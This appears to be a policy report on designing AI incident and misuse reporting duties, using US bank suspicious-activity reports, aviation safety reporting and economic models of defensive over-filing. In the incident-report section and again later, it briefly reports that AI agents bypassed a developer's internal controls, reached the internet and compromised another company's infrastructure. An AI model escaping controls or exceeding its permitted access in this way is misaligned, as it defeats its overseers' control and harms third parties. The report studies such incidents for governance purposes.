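# AI incident and misuse reporting: how to avoid defensive filing and useless volume

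## What a reporting duty is and how a report travels

A reporting duty is a legal obligation on a firm to tell a public authority about certain events. In the United States, airlines must report certain accidents, hospitals must report severe injuries to patients, and makers of medical devices must report malfunctions. Banks must report customers whose transactions look criminal. AI developers are the newest group with such a duty, under laws in the European Union, California and New York that require them to report serious incidents. US federal law has no general equivalent. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explained that a company that discovers alarming behaviour while testing a model may have no clear duty to disclose it, unless another law applies because of a data breach, an effect on investors, harm to consumers or a rule for its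 sector.

A reporting duty can fail by producing too few reports or too many. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviews research showing that, after some US states exempted encrypted data from their breach-notification laws, companies kept quiet even when thieves had also stolen the decryption key. At the other extreme, US financial firms filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in the 2025 fiscal year (FinCEN, *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025*, 2026), or about 13,000 a day. Designers have to weigh the reliability of the reports against the resources needed to process them, a trade-off that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls critical.

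### Incident reports and misuse reports

AI companies may have to file two kinds of reports. In an incident report, a developer or deployer tells an authority that its own AI system caused harm or could have caused it. In July 2026, for instance, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had bypassed its internal controls, reached the open internet and compromised the infrastructure of another company, Hugging Face. In a misuse report, a company tells an authority what a user did with an AI system or seems to be planning to do with one. For example, the user may have asked a chatbot for help with a bomb.

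A company has obvious reasons to stay silent about its own failures and few reasons to protect a stranger whose messages alarm it, so it tends to report too few incidents and too much suspected misuse. It also has less evidence about misuse. After an incident, the company holds most of what an investigator needs, including the activity logs, the system's configuration and the list of tools an agent could use. When it suspects a user is dangerous, it has only the conversation, and somebody else has to find out whether the person has bought chemicals or is writing a novel.

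One event can call for both an incident report and a misuse report. In Wei and Heim's example, an AI system produces a cyberweapon that criminals then use in an attack. The incident report would cover the failure of the developer's safeguards, and the misuse report would cover the criminals, who have an account with the developer. The two reports would go to different readers and contain different facts.

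### How a US bank reports a customer

The suspicious activity report, or SAR, is the established report most similar to the misuse report. US banks have filed SARs since 1996, under regulations that replaced criminal referral forms. According to *Bank Secrecy Act* (2009), a study by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, the Treasury extended the duty after the attacks of September 2001 to securities firms, casinos, insurers and money services businesses, such as firms that transmit money or cash cheques. The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US financial intelligence unit, which is the national agency that receives and analyses them.

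The legal test stands in eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, part of the government's online edition of federal regulations. A bank must file if a transaction, or several taken together, comes to at least $5,000 and the bank "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" any of the following:

- the money comes from crime, or the customer is trying to disguise money that does;
- the customer has arranged the transaction to evade the requirements of the Bank Secrecy Act, the statute behind the whole system;
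- the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose, or is out of character for this customer, and the bank has examined the facts and knows of no reasonable explanation.

This is a low standard. The bank does not have to prove a crime or even name one, and "reason to suspect" covers a bank that had the facts but drew no conclusion from them.

The dollar threshold for a SAR varies. For money services businesses it is $2,000, according to the eCFR text. The banking regulators' parallel rules, as GAO described them in 2009, set $25,000 for suspected crimes with no identifiable suspect and no minimum for abuse by a bank's own staff. *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties* (Roland, 2026) reports the director of FinCEN as saying that Treasury officials may raise the threshold. Banks also report cash transactions above a separate threshold of $10,000, with no suspicion required. A deposit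 just under $10,000 does not by itself call for a SAR, according to FinCEN guidance summarised in Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Streamlines SAR Guidance*. The bank needs some reason to think the customer is avoiding the cash report.

A bank has 30 calendar days to file from the day it first detects the relevant facts, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect. If the matter needs immediate attention, the bank must also phone a law enforcement agency at once. The report is secret, so bank staff may not tell the customer that it exists. They must refuse to produce it even under subpoena, and must inform FinCEN of the request. Regulators confirmed in a statement, covered in Law360's *Banks Can Discuss Fraud Without Disclosing SARs*, that staff may still discuss the suspected fraud with the customer as long as they do not reveal the report.

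Many officials can read a SAR, although the customer it concerns cannot. FinCEN gives 464 federal, state and local agencies access to its search tool, and their staff ran 2.52 million searches in fiscal 2025. Certain federal agencies ran another 61 million on complete copies of the data, which FinCEN transfers to them, according to the Treasury inspector general's *Audit of FinCEN's Management of BSA Data* (2026). A SAR is therefore an entry in a very large database, and an investigator may first come across it years later while searching for a name.

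### From event to feedback

Suppose a bank customer on a modest salary receives a dozen transfers from strangers in one week and sends the money abroad on the same day each time. This event is the first stage, and a report about it must go through seven more before it helps anyone: detection, the decision to file, filing, receipt, triage, action and feedback.

**Detection.** A bank's software may flag an account that departs from its usual pattern, or a clerk may notice something. If neither happens, no report is made. AI companies similarly use fast classifiers to screen conversations as they happen and slower ones to check the logs afterwards. These miss a good deal. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of incidents in generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the cases.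 The figure covers only one kind of service and excludes incidents nobody noticed. Some signs of trouble are also visible to a cloud provider, a company that built an app on the model, or the person who was harmed, but not to the developer.

A compliance officer receives the alert, looks into the customer, and either signs a report or records why not. GAO notes that this judgement may be subjective. Bankers told GAO that they sometimes filed reports they thought unnecessary because an examiner might later criticise them for not filing. Filing a report mainly to avoid blame is called defensive filing. Regulators told GAO that they could not determine how much of it occurred.

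Even institutions that are willing to report need a working system to file through. *FinCEN investigates cybersecurity incident, takes systems offline* (Otto, 2026) reported in November that FinCEN had shut down systems after an intrusion. Its main filing portal stayed up, but the agency had to extend deadlines for some filers. *US Bank Regulators Pledge No Enforcement Over BSA Reporting Failures* (Newsroom America, 2026) reported that the extension covered institutions that used a particular transfer method, and that four banking regulators promised not to penalise them for reports the disruption had delayed.

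**Receipt.** The agency has to be able to receive the report and store it in usable form. FinCEN revised its SAR form in 2006, but in 2009 GAO found that the new version was still not in use because the Internal Revenue Service's data system could not handle it. A filer may also not know where to send the report. Wei and Heim cite US cybersecurity, where 22 federal agencies run at least 45 reporting requirements, some of them duplicates. The Coast Guard's National Response Center is a simpler model. It serves as a single point of contact for reports of pollution, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea, and passes each report to the right agency.

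The next step is **triage**, which means sorting the reports by urgency and likely value. When GAO looked, teams of federal, state and local officers were reviewing the SARs from their area once a month. That may be often enough for tax fraud, but it is too slow for a planned attack, so the SAR rule requires a telephone call in urgent cases. The AI industry has no standard severity scale, which makes triage harder for the agencies that receive its reports, because one company's "critical" may be another's "moderate".

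**Action.** An investigator who takes up our customer's case can ask the bank for the supporting documents, which the bank must keep for five years. A report with too little detail goes no further than this stage. Public databases of AI incidents draw on news articles and voluntary submissions, and *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) finds that they lack the activity logs and system details an analyst would need to establish a cause. Law enforcement officials have testified that SARs can help months or years after filing, once the rest of a scheme comes to light, so it is hard to say how many filings are useless.

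Finally, the filer might learn whether the report was useful. During the period GAO studied, bank officials complained that they had no clear guidance on what investigators wanted. Compliance officers who never hear back have no way to improve their filing decisions. Filers may also leave if they can. Only 23 of about 800 US railway companies joined a voluntary scheme for reporting close calls, and some of those withdrew because they thought it was ineffective.

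### Precision, recall and base rate

Three quantities describe how well a reporting system separates real dangers from other cases. Precision is the share of filed reports that concern something real and serious. Recall is the share of real and serious events that get reported. The base rate is how common those events are among all the cases examined.

Suppose an AI company screens the accounts of 100,000 users, 100 of whom are planning violence, a base rate of one in a thousand. Its screening method flags 90 of the 100 planners and wrongly flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless users, or 1%. If the company reports everyone flagged, the authority receives 1,089 reports. Recall, the share of planners who are reported, is 90%. Precision, the share of reports that concern a planner, is 90 divided by 1,089, or about 8%, so about eleven in every twelve reports concern a harmless person.

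The company could set a stricter bar. Say it then catches only 60 planners but wrongly reports only 100 harmless users. Precision climbs to 37.5%, and 40 planners go unreported instead of 10. Now go back to the original method and suppose that planners were ten times as common. The company would report 900 of them along with 990 harmless users, and precision would be 48% with no improvement in the screening at all. In general, with base rate *b*, recall *r* and a false-alarm rate *f* among harmless cases,

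precision = *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

When *b* is tiny, harmless cases make up most of the denominator unless *f* is tiny too. Even a fairly good detector will therefore have low precision when its target is rare, so low precision does not prove carelessness.

Recall is much harder to observe than precision because unreported events are missing from the files, but it can be estimated. One study estimated that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft were reported to the US aviation regulator. Few AI incidents will be as easy to count, though, because bird strikes leave marks on the aircraft.

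### What the reports are for

A precision of 8% might be tolerable if the authority plans to look for patterns in a database of reports, but it is far too low if the authority plans to send police to someone's door.

For emergency response, the authority needs a report within minutes or hours. A short message with a name, a place and a callback number is enough, though part of it may turn out to be wrong. Wei and Heim leave emergency reporting systems out of their main analysis because they need a sharply different design.

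Reports used for enforcement can arrive later but must contain more evidence, including who did what and when, with preserved documents to prove it. They usually concern harm that has already happened, and the law requires them because few firms volunteer evidence against themselves. Such duties can change behaviour. Kesari (2023), cited by Wei and Heim, found that mandatory reporting of cybersecurity incidents to state attorneys general reduced consumer complaints of identity theft by about 10%, possibly because it deterred firms from unsafe practices.

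Learning across an industry depends heavily on near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. For example, an AI system might produce a political deepfake that social media platforms remove before it spreads. Near misses matter because they are so common. In one hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents had harmed nobody and fewer than 1% had caused major harm. Learning from near misses requires technical detail and candour, but seldom the name of the person at fault. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) notes that international aviation rules therefore require no-blame investigations of near misses. AI has no widely adopted system of this kind, according to Sidhu and colleagues.

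Reports used for statistics need the least detail, only a few fields, but the most consistency with one another. Every filer has to apply the same definition, and each event should be counted once. The second condition is hard to meet for AI. If the same fault in one model harms people through fifty different apps, it could count as one incident or fifty, and Sidhu and colleagues list this question as unsolved.

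Wei and Heim found that few systems pursue both learning and accountability, because pilots and companies will not freely describe their own mistakes to an agency that can fine them. US aviation separates the two. NASA, which does not regulate airlines, runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has received more than two million reports since 1975. NASA removes names from the reports, and the aviation regulator cannot use them for enforcement, with certain exceptions.

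### Seven design choices

Wei and Heim reviewed reporting in nine US industries, from nuclear power to healthcare, and sorted the choices in designing a reporting system into seven dimensions. The table applies these dimensions to the aviation system and the SAR.

| Dimension | Aviation Safety Reporting System | Suspicious activity report |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning | Mainly enforcement against customers |
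| Who reports, and to whom | Aviation staff, to NASA | Financial firms, to FinCEN |
| Type of incident (safety, rights or security) | Safety | Suspected crime, which fits none of the three |
| How far the risk has materialised | Mostly hazards and near misses | Anything from an attempt to a completed crime |
| Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary | Mandatory above the dollar floor |
| Anonymity of the reporter | Confidential, with names removed | Known to the authorities, secret from the customer |
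| What follows a report | Safety warnings to the industry | Database searches and investigations |

The framework fits the third row poorly because its incident types were designed to classify harm by what happened to or through a technical system. That suits incident reports well, but a misuse report is an accusation against a person, who will usually not know of it and cannot correct it. The banks' experience is therefore a better guide to misuse reporting than the pilots'.

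## Why filers report too much or too little

A compliance officer with a doubtful case has to weigh the staff time a report takes against the risk of a penalty for not filing. The bank faces that penalty only if the customer proves to be a criminal, the authorities learn of it, and they decide to punish the bank. Simple algebra gives the weakest suspicion at which filing is still the cheaper choice. Adding one more term suggests that a company will not report its own failures even when it is certain of them.

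### The filing cut-off

Let *p* be the probability that a case is real, *q* the chance that the authorities discover a real case the bank did not report, *F* the fine for missing it and *c* the cost of filing. Silence then costs the bank *pqF* on average. Filing is cheaper whenever *pqF* exceeds *c*, that is, whenever

*p* > *c* / (*qF*).

Suppose filing a report costs a bank $200, the chance of discovery is 5% and the fine is $1 million. The cut-off is then 200 / 50,000, or 0.4%, so the bank saves money by reporting any customer with more than a 1 in 250 chance of being guilty. If lawmakers raise the fine tenfold, the cut-off drops to 0.04%, or 1 in 2,500, even though the bank knows no more about its customers than before. A tenfold rise in the chance of discovery would have the same effect, because the chance of discovery and the fine affect the cut-off only through their product, *qF*.

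The cut-off describes the weakest report the bank will file, so precision across all its reports will be higher than 0.4%. How much higher depends on how many weak cases the bank sees.

Now suppose that each false report costs the bank an extra amount *r*. A report is false with probability 1 − *p*, so filing costs *c* + (1 − *p*)*r* on average, and the cut-off becomes

*p* > (*c* + *r*) / (*qF* + *r*).

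With *r* at $500, the cut-off rises to 700 / 50,500, or about 1.4%, three and a half times its earlier level. In practice, *r* is small for a US bank. The authorities do not fine banks for reporting innocent people. *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data* (Unger and van Waarden, 2009) adds that federal law tries to shield banks from lawsuits by the customers they report, although a bank may still lose the customer.

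False suspicion mostly harms people other than the filer. Investigators lose time, and customers may suffer more serious harm. Former politicians, mosques and migrant churches told the Netherlands Court of Audit (2026) about intrusive bank checks, after which some could not open an account or send money to family abroad.

*F* also need not be a fine. Adams and Reese's *SAR Quality Over Quantity* (2026), a law firm's interview with a senior criminal investigator at the US tax agency, attributes defensive filing mainly to the fear of examiners that bankers described to GAO. An examiner who reviews an unreported case seldom knows whether the customer was guilty, so the examiner judges whether the decision looks defensible on paper. If there is a 2% chance of criticism that would cost the bank $20,000 in extra work and strained relations, silence costs $400 on average whatever the value of *p*,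 while filing costs $200. The bank would then report even a customer it believed to be entirely innocent.

### Takáts's model of crying wolf

The cut-off explains why a bank files weak reports, but not why those reports do harm, since an investigator could perhaps ignore them. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (2007), an IMF working paper by the economist Előd Takáts, explains the harm. It appeared in the *Journal of Law, Economics, and Organization* in 2011. The title refers to the fable of the boy who raised so many false alarms that nobody came when the wolf did.

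The model has a bank, a government investigator and a single transaction, which is money laundering with some known probability. If the bank pays to monitor the transaction, it receives a high or low signal that is right more often than not. The bank cannot pass this signal on, because a short form has no room for everything a branch knows about its customer, and no one can reconstruct later what the bank knew at the time. So the investigator sees only whether the bank has filed a report.

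The investigator then decides how hard to investigate. More effort raises the chance of uncovering the truth, but the cost rises steeply, so it makes sense to concentrate on the transactions most likely to be criminal. Finally, if the government prosecutes laundering in a transaction that the bank did not report, it fines the bank. It does not penalize the bank for reporting an honest customer.

In an illustrative case, 10% of transactions are laundering and the bank's signal is right 90% of the time. The signal is then high for 18% of transactions, and half of those are laundering, compared with only 1.2% of transactions with a low signal. If the bank reports only high signals, the investigator can look hard at the reported transactions and almost ignore the others. Assume the cost of investigation is such that the chance the investigator should aim for of uncovering the truth about a transaction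 equals the probability that it is laundering. The investigator then uncovers about 45% of all laundering.

If the bank reports every transaction, its reports don help the investigator tell which ones are likely to be laundering. Each transaction again has a 10% chance of being laundering, so the investigator gives each the same modest attention, and the share uncovered falls to 10%, the same as if the bank had filed no reports.

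The size of the fine determines which outcome occurs. Suppose that monitoring a transaction costs $200 and filing a report costs another $200. In Takáts's model, the bank monitors nothing if the fine is below about $26,000. Between $26,000 and about $215,000, there is no stable outcome in which each side sticks to one course of action. Between $215,000 and about $1.34 million, the bank monitors and reports only high signals, and above $1.34 million it reports everything. That last threshold is the fine at which the filing cut-off, *c*/(*qF*), falls to 1.2%, the probability of guilt after a low signal. Here *q*, the chance that the investigator uncovers an unreported crime, is also 1.2%.

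Prosecutions therefore rise at first as the fine increases, but later fall back to where they started. Takáts called this the "Information Laffer curve", after the curve that shows tax revenue rising and then falling as the tax rate increases. Excessive fines leave society worse off than no fines, because the bank spends money on monitoring and filing from which the investigator learns nothing.

The model also implies that the fine should go down when the crime becomes more harmful. Investigators search harder for a more harmful crime, including among unreported transactions, and this raises *q*. The bank is then under more pressure to file even if the fine stays the same. Takáts concluded that the higher fines in the Patriot Act, the US law passed after the September 2001 attacks, were an understandable mistake.

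His main remedy is therefore to lower the fine until it falls within the useful range. He also proposed that supervisors promise banks with a good reporting record a period free of fines, and that the government charge a fee for each report. Each report makes every other report a little less informative, and the fee would make banks take account of this harm, which they otherwise ignore. The government could return the money to the industry as a whole without weakening the fee's effect.

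A fee is necessary when filing costs much less than monitoring. Any fine large enough to make the bank monitor will then also make it report everything. In the example above, this happens once monitoring costs more than 7.2 times as much as filing. If software cut the cost of a report from $200 to $20 and monitoring still cost $200, no fine would work unless the government also charged a fee.

Takáts warned in his 2006 draft that technology would probably make filing cheaper, and banks are now automating much of this work. The large Dutch banks expect to cut about 2,600 anti-laundering jobs within two years as they turn to AI, according to DutchNews' *Banks urged to focus money laundering checks on high risk cases* (2026). AI may also make monitoring cheaper, and the effect on reporting depends on which cost falls faster.

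A fee differs from the penalty *r* because the bank pays it on every report, true or false. The difference is small when most marginal reports are false. In the earlier example, a $500 fee also gives a cut-off of 1.4%. The fee is easier to run because nobody has to rule on whether a report was false.

### Tests in three countries

Takáts tested the model against US figures. Fines and restitution for laundering offences rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001, and FinCEN's fines for unfiled reports rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Banks' filings grew more than twice as fast after 2001 as before. But prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined, while estimated laundering stayed at about 8% of GDP.

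The pattern fits the model, but it comes from a few yearly figures for one country. Prosecutors may have brought fewer laundering cases for other reasons, and the decline began before FinCEN imposed its first such fine in 2002. Takáts called the evidence scattered and offered his remedies as suggestions for debate.

The Netherlands had much weaker penalties for not reporting in the same decade. The maximum fine was €150,000, and Unger and van Waarden put the probability of receiving any fine at almost nil. Dutch filers other than money-transfer firms sent 50,631 reports in 2005 and 25,093 in 2007. The Dutch financial intelligence unit judged 48% of the banks' reports in 2007 to be suspicious, and money-laundering convictions rose from 113 in 2004 to 427 in 2007.

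Low fines thus went together with few reports, but good ones, as Takáts would expect. But the volume probably also dropped because in 2005 the government raised one of the reporting thresholds for banks from €10,000 to €15,000 and let them rely more on their own judgement. The high share of reports that the unit found suspicious also partly reflects its ability to check each one against police, tax and social security records.

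Later events in the Netherlands are better evidence, because the penalties changed. Regulators imposed large fines on several banks, and DutchNews reports that the banks then hired so many people that about one in five employees now works on preventing money laundering. Banks filed 5,900 reports in 2007. According to the Netherlands Court of Audit, they filed nearly 250,000 in 2020 and more than 530,000 in 2024.

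Fines cannot explain all of this growth. In *Dutch FIU Overwhelmed by Blanket Reporting of Funds Tied to High-Risk Nations*, Couvée describes a rule that made institutions report transactions solely because they involved countries on an EU blacklist. The rule produced hundreds of thousands of extra reports in one year, and fewer than 1% of them contained possible evidence of crime. The Dutch case also does not show whether the reports became less informative, which is the more important half of Takáts's prediction. The Court of Audit found that neither the intelligence unit nor the central bank checks the quality of what banks send.

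*The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) covers 736 Italian banks in 2012 and 2013, 325 of which were inspected. It compares the change in each inspected bank's reports, from the quarter before the inspection to the quarter after, with the change at similar banks that were not inspected. Inspected banks filed about 18% more reports. Italy's financial intelligence unit rates every report for risk, and the share rated high-risk did not change measurably. Nearly all of the increase came from banks whose inspection led to a reprimand or stronger action.

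This result counts against the simplest version of the crying-wolf story, in which pressure produces only useless reports. Banks under pressure found more cases of about the same quality as before, which suggests they had not been looking hard enough. In Takáts's terms, Italian fines may have been on the rising part of the curve. A later version of the study, *Anti-money-laundering oversight and banks’ reporting of suspicious transactions* (2024), added data on what investigators did with the reports and again found that the increase was not concentrated in low-quality reports.

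Supervisors did not choose banks at random, so inspected banks may have differed from the others in ways the researchers could not correct for. The comparison also cannot detect the harm that concerned Takáts most. Inspected and uninspected banks report to the same unit, so if one bank's extra reports take attention away from everyone else's, both groups are affected equally and the difference between them does not change.

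In *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?*, another Italian team (Dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022) reached a less favourable verdict. They studied the years after 2009, when Italy began to rely more on banks' own judgement of risk, and estimated that banks demanded less and less evidence before filing. They concluded that Italian bankers were "likely" to cry wolf. The share of analysed reports that the intelligence unit dismissed rose from 7.5% in 2008 to 20.7% in 2009.

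By 2012 that share had fallen back to 5.4%, an improvement the researchers attributed to a new computer system at the unit. Their estimate of how much evidence banks demanded is also partly circular. They derived it from the ratio of reports to recorded crimes such as fraud and drug trafficking, so any rise in filing that outpaces crime will look like a lower standard of evidence. Gara and colleagues' comparison of individual banks deserves more weight.

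Dalla Pellegrina and colleagues identify a gap in Takáts's model, which treats the amount of laundering as fixed. In their model, criminals respond to the risk of being reported, so a bank that files more readily may deter some of them. But a criminal gains from giving up crime only if honest customers are less likely to be reported, and this advantage disappears when the bank reports nearly everyone.

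The assumption that a report says only yes or no is also too strong. Italian banks must grade each report from 1 to 5, and the investigator Adams and Reese interviewed considers the written narrative the most important part of a SAR. The more a bank can say about how strong its suspicion is, the less a weak report obscures a strong one. Weak reports also do less harm when an agent searches the database for a name than when an agent reads through the month's filings to find a new case.

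Unger and van Waarden doubt that governments can simply lower the fines. American law relies on heavy penalties in most fields, while Dutch regulators traditionally preferred advice and negotiation. Leniency towards banks that missed money launderers might be politically impossible in the United States, even if it produced better reports. Dutch regulators have since imposed large fines too, so leniency also looks hard to sustain in the Netherlands.

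### Reporting oneself

In all of this the filer reports somebody else. A company that reports its own failure bears a further cost, *s*, for the exposure that the report creates. This includes lawsuits, damage to its reputation, closer attention from regulators and any penalty for the failure itself. Some of this would follow anyway if the authorities found out on their own, so *s* counts only the extra exposure that comes from reporting. The company knows that the incident happened, which makes *p* equal to 1, and it reports only if

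*qF* > *c* + *s*.

The table uses the same illustrative fine, chance of discovery and filing cost for two decisions by an AI company. One is whether to report a user who has a 1% chance of being dangerous, and the other is whether to report an incident that the company knows its own system caused.

| Illustrative figures | Report about a user | Report about the company's own incident |
|---|---|---|
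| Probability that the case is real (*p*) | 1% | 100% |
| Expected penalty for silence (*pqF*) | $500 | $50,000 |
| Cost of filing (*c*) | $200 | $200 |
| Extra exposure from reporting (*s*) | $0 | $400,000 |
| Cheaper choice | File | Stay silent |

The company reports a person who is almost certainly harmless but conceals an incident it is sure about. A fine of just over $8 million would make it report the incident. The same fine would be far too high for misuse reports, because the company would then gain by reporting anyone with a one in 2,000 chance of being dangerous.

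This contrast is inferred from the filing rule using invented numbers, and the evidence is stronger for one half than for the other. Several observations fit the prediction of silence. Companies kept quiet about stolen encryption keys when US breach laws gave them an exemption that reduced *F* to zero but left *s* in place. No law requires anyone to contribute to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and Wei and Heim note that most of its top contributors come from civil society.

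Collisions between aircraft and birds are a useful comparison because few people blame the airline for them. An estimated 91% are reported, which is what the rule predicts when *s* is close to zero. The rule also predicts a high rate when *q* is high, which is plausible here because at least ten reporting systems besides the main one supplied records of such collisions. The reporting rate alone is not enough to tell which matters more.

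OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that its agents had broken into another company's systems appears to contradict the prediction, but the two can be reconciled. The other company might have discovered the intrusion and made it public, so silence was risky and speaking first added little exposure. OpenAI may also have valued a reputation for candour. But nobody outside a company can observe *s*, and a sceptic could explain almost any disclosure this way after the fact. The rule is more useful for comparing duties to report than for predicting what one company will do.

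The evidence for over-filing about users comes almost entirely from banks. An AI company that faces no penalty for failing to report a user has an *F* of zero, so under the rule it has no defensive reason to file. It may even report too few users if it worries about privacy complaints or lost customers. AI companies should start to over-file when a legislature imposes a serious penalty for missed cases, or when victims start to win lawsuits against companies that failed to report.

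Some misuse reports also have a large *s*. If a chatbot helped a user with a weapon, a report about that user would also reveal that the company's safeguards had failed. With the figures in the table, the company would not report the user even if it were certain they were dangerous, because the expected penalty of $50,000 is far below the $400,000 of exposure. If the chatbot had refused, the report would reveal no such failure, and the company would file even if it saw only a 1% chance that the user was dangerous. The authority would then receive many reports about users the chatbot had refused and few about users it had helped.

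## What decades of bank reports show

US financial firms filed 4.3 million SARs in fiscal 2022 and more in every year since, reaching 4.8 million in fiscal 2025, according to FinCEN. They also filed 21.5 million reports of large cash transactions that year. Firms get little feedback on their reports, and GAO has reported that they want to hear more about whether the reports are useful. Estimates of the share that are useful run from under 1% to over 60%, mainly because each estimate counts something different.

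### Volume and concentration

Comparisons over time need some care because SARs are counted in two ways. *More SARs, not better ones* (Butler, 2026) notes that the usual totals cover only original reports. They leave out follow-up reports on continuing activity, roughly 15% of filings, and corrections and amendments, another 5%. *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (Forvis Mazars, 2026) puts this narrower count at 4.105 million for calendar 2025, 8% more than in 2024. The total for 2018 was 2.1 million (ABA Banking Journal, 2019), so filings have nearly doubled in seven years. The omitted reports probably explain the gap between 4.1 million and FinCEN's 4.8 million.

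About 335,000 firms and other filers are registered with FinCEN, but a few large banks file most of the reports that come from banks. The Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large US banks, surveyed 19 of its members for *Getting to Effectiveness*. They filed more than 640,000 SARs in 2017. Based on figures in GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), all US banks together filed about a million in 2018, so those 19 banks, out of more than 5,000, probably filed nearly two-thirds of the total. Butler reports that the largest institutions file more than 500 SARs a day, while the average community bank files fewer than one a week.

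The national trend therefore depends heavily on decisions in a few compliance departments. If one of them lowers its threshold for filing, the US total can rise noticeably even if crime doesn't. Butler expects AI agents to raise the total in a similar way. A small team that now works through a handful of cases a week could handle dozens with their help, and smaller banks would start using agents once the largest had.

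Reports have multiplied in Europe too. In *Do More Suspicious Transaction Reports Lead to More Convictions for Money Laundering?*, Jensen, Hansen and Rose (2025) calculated that reports per head rose by almost 240% in the average country between 2006 and 2014. They used counts for 28 countries from *From Suspicion to Action* (2017), by Europol, the EU's police agency. The Dutch intelligence unit received almost 3.5 million reports of unusual transactions in 2024, up from 2.3 million in 2023, according to AML Intelligence's *Number of STRs in Netherlands surges in 2024* (2025).

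Totals from different countries are hard to compare. The Dutch ask for reports of unusual transactions, while most countries ask for reports of suspicious ones. In the European data, the yearly number of reports ranged from fewer than 4 to more than 2,300 per 100,000 people, a spread too wide to reflect differences in crime alone.

### How many reports are useful

The banks' own estimates are among the lowest. The Bank Policy Institute asked its members how often law enforcement followed up on a report with questions. Among banks that tracked these inquiries, the median was 4% of SARs. For cash reports, the average was 0.44%. *Testimony of Greg Baer*, given to the US Senate in 2018 by a representative of the large banks, put the share of SARs with any follow-up at less than 10%, and close to zero for some categories.

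These figures come from an industry that wants lighter rules, and only some of the 19 banks kept the necessary records. More seriously, contact with the bank is a poor sign of whether investigators used a report. An investigator can take an address or an associate's name from a SAR without calling the bank that filed it. The survey was also done in 2018 about reports from 2017, so slow investigations had little time to reach them.

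The heads of financial intelligence units are not much more positive. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British think tank, interviewed past and present heads for a 2017 study of six countries, including the United States, Britain and Canada. Hardy's *Suspicious Activity Reports Rarely Provide “Operational Value” to Law Enforcement Investigations* recounts that they consistently put the share of reports with no operational value to active investigations at 80% to 90%. They were well placed to judge, but their figures are estimates from experience, and some of the reports they counted as having no value to active investigations may still help later ones.

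Counting only the reports that match a known suspect gives a still lower figure. FinCEN gives the number of SARs from fiscal 2025 that named subjects of FBI investigations in five programmes, including complex financial crime, terrorism and public corruption. These add up to about 20,000, or 0.4% of the year's SARs. The true share of useful reports must be higher, because the FBI has other programmes and many other agencies search the same database.

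At the other extreme, FinCEN's system records whether an agency has viewed or downloaded a report. FinCEN's director said in a December 2019 speech, cited by GAO, that law enforcement had reviewed at least 60% of all SARs. Some of those reviews are part of the local teams' routine monthly reading, and a report counts as reviewed even if the reader closed it after ten seconds.

| What counts as use | Share of SARs | Where the figure comes from |
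|---|---|---|
| An agency viewed or downloaded the report | At least 60% | FinCEN in 2019, cited by GAO |
| It had operational value to an active investigation | 10–20% | RUSI's interviews in six countries, recounted by Hardy |
| Law enforcement contacted the bank about it | 4% at the median bank | Bank Policy Institute, reports from 2017 |
| It named an FBI subject in one of five programmes | About 0.4% | Calculated from FinCEN's figures for fiscal 2025 |

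The same SAR could count as used in the first row and as useless in the other three. Investigators have no agreed definition either. Some law enforcement agencies told GAO in 2022 that they had difficulty determining what it means to "use" a report.

Useful reports are even harder to count in large cases. FinCEN gives annual awards to investigations that made good use of financial reports, and the 37 successful prosecutions nominated in fiscal 2025 drew on 16,172 of them, an average of more than 400 per case. An investigator tracing a network of accounts may need all 400 together to see the pattern, even though losing almost any one of them wouldn't change the result.

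### What investigators say

In surveys, the people who read the reports rate them much more favorably. For its 2020 study, GAO surveyed 5,257 investigators, analysts and prosecutors at six federal agencies, including the FBI, the Drug Enforcement Administration and the Secret Service, about their work from 2015 to 2018. About 57% replied. GAO estimated that 72% of those who conducted investigations had used SARs, cash reports or other Bank Secrecy Act filings. Half of all personnel found SARs very useful, and another 22% found them somewhat useful.

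Use of the reports varied greatly by type of crime. Among staff who worked on fraud, 89% had used them, compared with 27% for human trafficking and 14% for the spread of weapons of mass destruction. GAO suggested that use was low for human trafficking partly because the form had no separate category for it until 2018, so investigators had no systematic way to find the relevant reports.

This survey is the best of its kind, with a known population and published margins of error, but it measures the share of investigators who find reports useful. The share of reports they find useful could be far smaller. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) shows how large the gap can be. GAO surveyed all 327 law enforcement agencies with direct access to FinCEN's database, and 60% answered. An estimated 96% of agencies used cash reports, and 91% considered them important. Yet in fiscal 2023, agencies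 opened fewer than 3% of the cash reports filed over the previous ten years.

FinCEN's own survey has the same limitation and a weaker design. About 1,400 users of its search tool responded in fiscal 2025, and 91% of those who search the data called the results valuable for detecting and deterring crime. FinCEN warns that the response rate was below 80% and that nobody checked how nonrespondents might differ. Users who find little in the database presumably have less reason to respond.

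Case records don't depend on opinion, but they are easy to misread. In fiscal 2025, 88.6% of the cases opened by criminal investigators at the IRS, the US tax agency, had a financial report associated with the main subject. This shows only that a report existed, and people who commit financial crimes often generate reports whether or not anyone reads them. The share of investigations that began with a report is a better measure. It was 11.7%, and about nine-tenths of those investigations began with a SAR.

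The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank critical of the Bank Secrecy Act, misreads these numbers when it states that SARs started 11.7% of IRS investigations and cash reports another 9.2%. In FinCEN's text, cash reports account for 9.2% of that 11.7%, so SARs started about 10% of investigations and cash reports about 1%. Cato's broader complaint, that FinCEN gives percentages without the context needed to interpret them, is fair.

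None of these studies measures recall, so a system that investigators praise could still be missing most of the crime.

### The value of an unread report

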